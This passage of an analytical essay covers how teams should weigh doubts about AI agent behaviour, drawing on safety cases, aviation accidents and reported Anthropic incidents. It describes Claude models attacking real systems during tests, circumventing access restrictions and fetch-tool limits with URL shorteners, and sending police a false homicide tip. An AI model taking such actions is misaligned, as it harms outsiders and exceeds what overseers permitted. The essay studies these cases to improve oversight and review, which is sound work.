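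Anthropic had run into the same problem in September, when it simulated an earlier incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a related replication, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the replication can't show what they would do if they believed the target was real.

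### The objection that caution accumulates

Safeguards will accumulate if a team installs them after a single alarm but seldom removes them after a single reassurance. Suppose the team checks 100 possible arrows, of which two are real, with the same error rates as before. It can expect 1.6 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about three-quarters of the resulting safeguards will guard against effects that don't exist. If the team repeats this every few months and removes few safeguards, the system will eventually be full of restrictions that nobody can explain.

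Safeguards that each pass the cost test may still be harmful in combination, because they rely on the same people's limited attention. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms from patient monitors begin to respond slowly or turn the alarms off. Suppose ten safeguards send suspicious requests to the same human reviewers, and each prevents an expected loss of 5. If adding an eleventh made the reviewers miss a tenth of what the first ten flag, those ten would prevent 5 less in total. The eleventh would prevent a loss of 5 at most, so it would at best offset that reduction, and the company would still have to pay for it.

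The objection is strongest where the possible harm is extreme. If L is large enough, C / L is close to zero, and a team following the formula would add a safeguard against almost any arrow it could imagine. That team should instead choose the combination of safeguards that prevents the most harm with the staff and attention it has, rather than compare each safeguard with its own threshold.

None of this makes weak reassurance stronger, but it does give the team a reason to make strong reassurance easier to get. On the day it installs a safeguard, the team can schedule the decisive test and write down which result would justify removing the safeguard. Letting safeguards expire automatically would be simpler, but a busy team would then lose its protection because nobody had found time for the test.

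### How safety engineers treat open doubts

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often have to justify operating a system while some doubts remain. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A doubt that could undermine part of the argument is called a defeater. The unexpected arrow from job title to agreement would be a defeater for the claim that the agent treats all users alike.

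*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, ties confidence in a claim to the number and severity of the defeaters, or reasons for doubt, that engineers have considered and dealt with. Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim remains unsupported while investigators can neither refute nor confirm a defeater, so the designers' 75% confidence would not be enough to justify removing the filter. The procedure suits reassuring claims, but taken literally it lets a trivial doubt block a claim as firmly as a serious one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a looser practice. Because calculating confidence is still a research topic, engineers work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters much.

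Practitioners often struggle to identify doubts about a safety case systematically, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), and the assumptions they overlook can give them false confidence. Causal discovery may help even when it is unreliable, because it can raise doubts that hadn't occurred to the designers.

For each defeater, *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for including it, the assumptions behind it and the harm it could lead to. The record matters most when a team dismisses a doubt, because reviewers can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to make an argument look rigorous. A team could do this with the 0.25 by choosing assumptions that suit the decision it prefers.

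Engineers have good arguments for these practices but little controlled evidence that they prevent accidents, and at least one safety case failed badly. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the document had missed the danger, partly because those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe and wrote the document to confirm that belief.

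Accident investigators compare design assumptions with what people and machines did. Boeing had assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly recognize and counter an automatic flight-control function that activated wrongly. After two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the multiple alerts that the pilots faced at once.

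An interim safeguard shouldn't depend on the disputed belief. After the first of the two crashes, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering the fault, and the aircraft kept flying. That safeguard could work only if pilots responded as Boeing had assumed, which was the belief in doubt. Similarly, if the dispute is about whether an agent obeys its instructions, a stricter instruction is a poor safeguard.

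### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The designers had expected their tests not to affect outsiders, and the logs contradicted that expectation, although nobody used a causal discovery algorithm.

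The best-documented case is a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted through a web form. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but not filling in forms. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

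Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. The order of its search explains part of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which the models were supposed to have no internet access, and only later covered tests that deliberately allowed it. Looking first where the worst harm seemed likely was sensible, but a team that follows its own expectations will look last for the effects it believes can't occur. It could offset this by also reading a random sample of the runs it considers safe. If one run in 1,000 contains a problem, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such run.

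Anthropic told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ), and wrote that it had done so as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The nine or ten days after the discovery are harder to defend than the 72 days before it, because the police needed to know that the tip was false regardless of why the model had written it.

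Anthropic's interim restriction was better designed. The company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It could do this without settling on an explanation, and it wrote that its view of the cases might change with further analysis. The restriction is also reversible and doesn't rely on a model following instructions. However, the company learns less about how its models behave on real websites.

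The condition for lifting it is less convincing. When Anthropic tried new blocking software on the described cases, it stopped all of them, but the company already knew about those cases. Cases the software's developers had never seen would be a better test. Rijo also notes that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't estimate how likely another incident is.

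### Six steps toward a verdict

Once a team has decided on an interim safeguard, it can start to resolve the conflict. It should begin with the steps that take the least work, because they sometimes make the others unnecessary.

1. Record expectations before looking at more data. Each designer writes down how likely the disputed arrow is and which result would change their mind. After the discovery of emergent misalignment, many people said they had expected it, and without a written record nobody can check such a claim. The team should also write down what it will do after each possible result, which will show whether a planned test could change anything.

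2. Check the logging and the variable definitions. Missing runs or a variable that is too coarse can cause the whole conflict. The team should also save a copy of the logs and the current model version, since an update could make the original behavior impossible to reproduce.

3. Question the experts separately. Once the lead designer has spoken, the others' agreement is weak evidence. The interviewer should ask whether each person means a direct or an indirect effect, and whether the belief comes from the code, from watching the system or from a prediction about something nobody has tried.

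4. Test both graphs, with the same tests and cutoffs. People tend to look for faults in the result they dislike, and a graph can seem reliable only because nobody tried to reject it. The table of symptoms and likely culprits can then suggest what to check next.

5. Run the cheapest decisive intervention. For the job title, that is the rerun of saved requests, with only the title changed and the random numbers fixed. Suppose the smallest effect that matters would change one answer in 20. With 59 requests, the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one change if the effect exists, which makes the test worth 0.52. With 100 requests, the test is worth 0.72, so if each run costs a few cents, the extra 41 are a bargain.

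6. Log the verdict, including the original predictions, the evidence, any doubts the team dismissed and the fate of the safeguard. These records can become the seed questions that Cooke's method needs to weight experts by their accuracy. They also show how often the discovery method raises false alarms, which can replace a number the team had to guess.

### Who should decide

Designers have to take part in this process, because they know the code and can suggest the best tests. They also have a stake in the result. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests with a misconfigured network. It described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, since Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

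Anthropic then tested this explanation by rerunning the models from points within the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that the network was real should have made it stop, but they didn't meaningfully change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

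Designers can refute their own explanation by running the right experiment. But the same assessment suggests that outside scrutiny helps even before the reviewers start. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found them while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

How much an outside reviewer can contribute depends on their access and on who controls publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked from that report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a company's right to veto reviews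 makes favorable ones weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether it has blocked unfavorable ones.

For the cybersecurity incidents, METR received much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers gained employee-level access to internal systems in October, which raised questions about their independence. Reviewers who work that closely with a company may come to share its assumptions. But a reviewer who sees only a finished report can't check the logs or rerun a disputed step, so the wider access is probably worth the risk for a causal question, provided the reviewer can publish without the company's consent.

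Few disputes over a single arrow will justify an outside investigation. A company could give the others to an engineer who didn't build the component and doesn't report to anyone who did. The engineer should be able to impose a short restriction without the designers' agreement, and should judge the result by the criteria everyone wrote down in the first step. The company should hold the engineer responsible for unnecessary safeguards as well as for harm that gets through, because an engineer blamed only for missed harm would have no reason ever to remove a safeguard. Designers have little reason to keep a safeguard if they bear only the burden of it.
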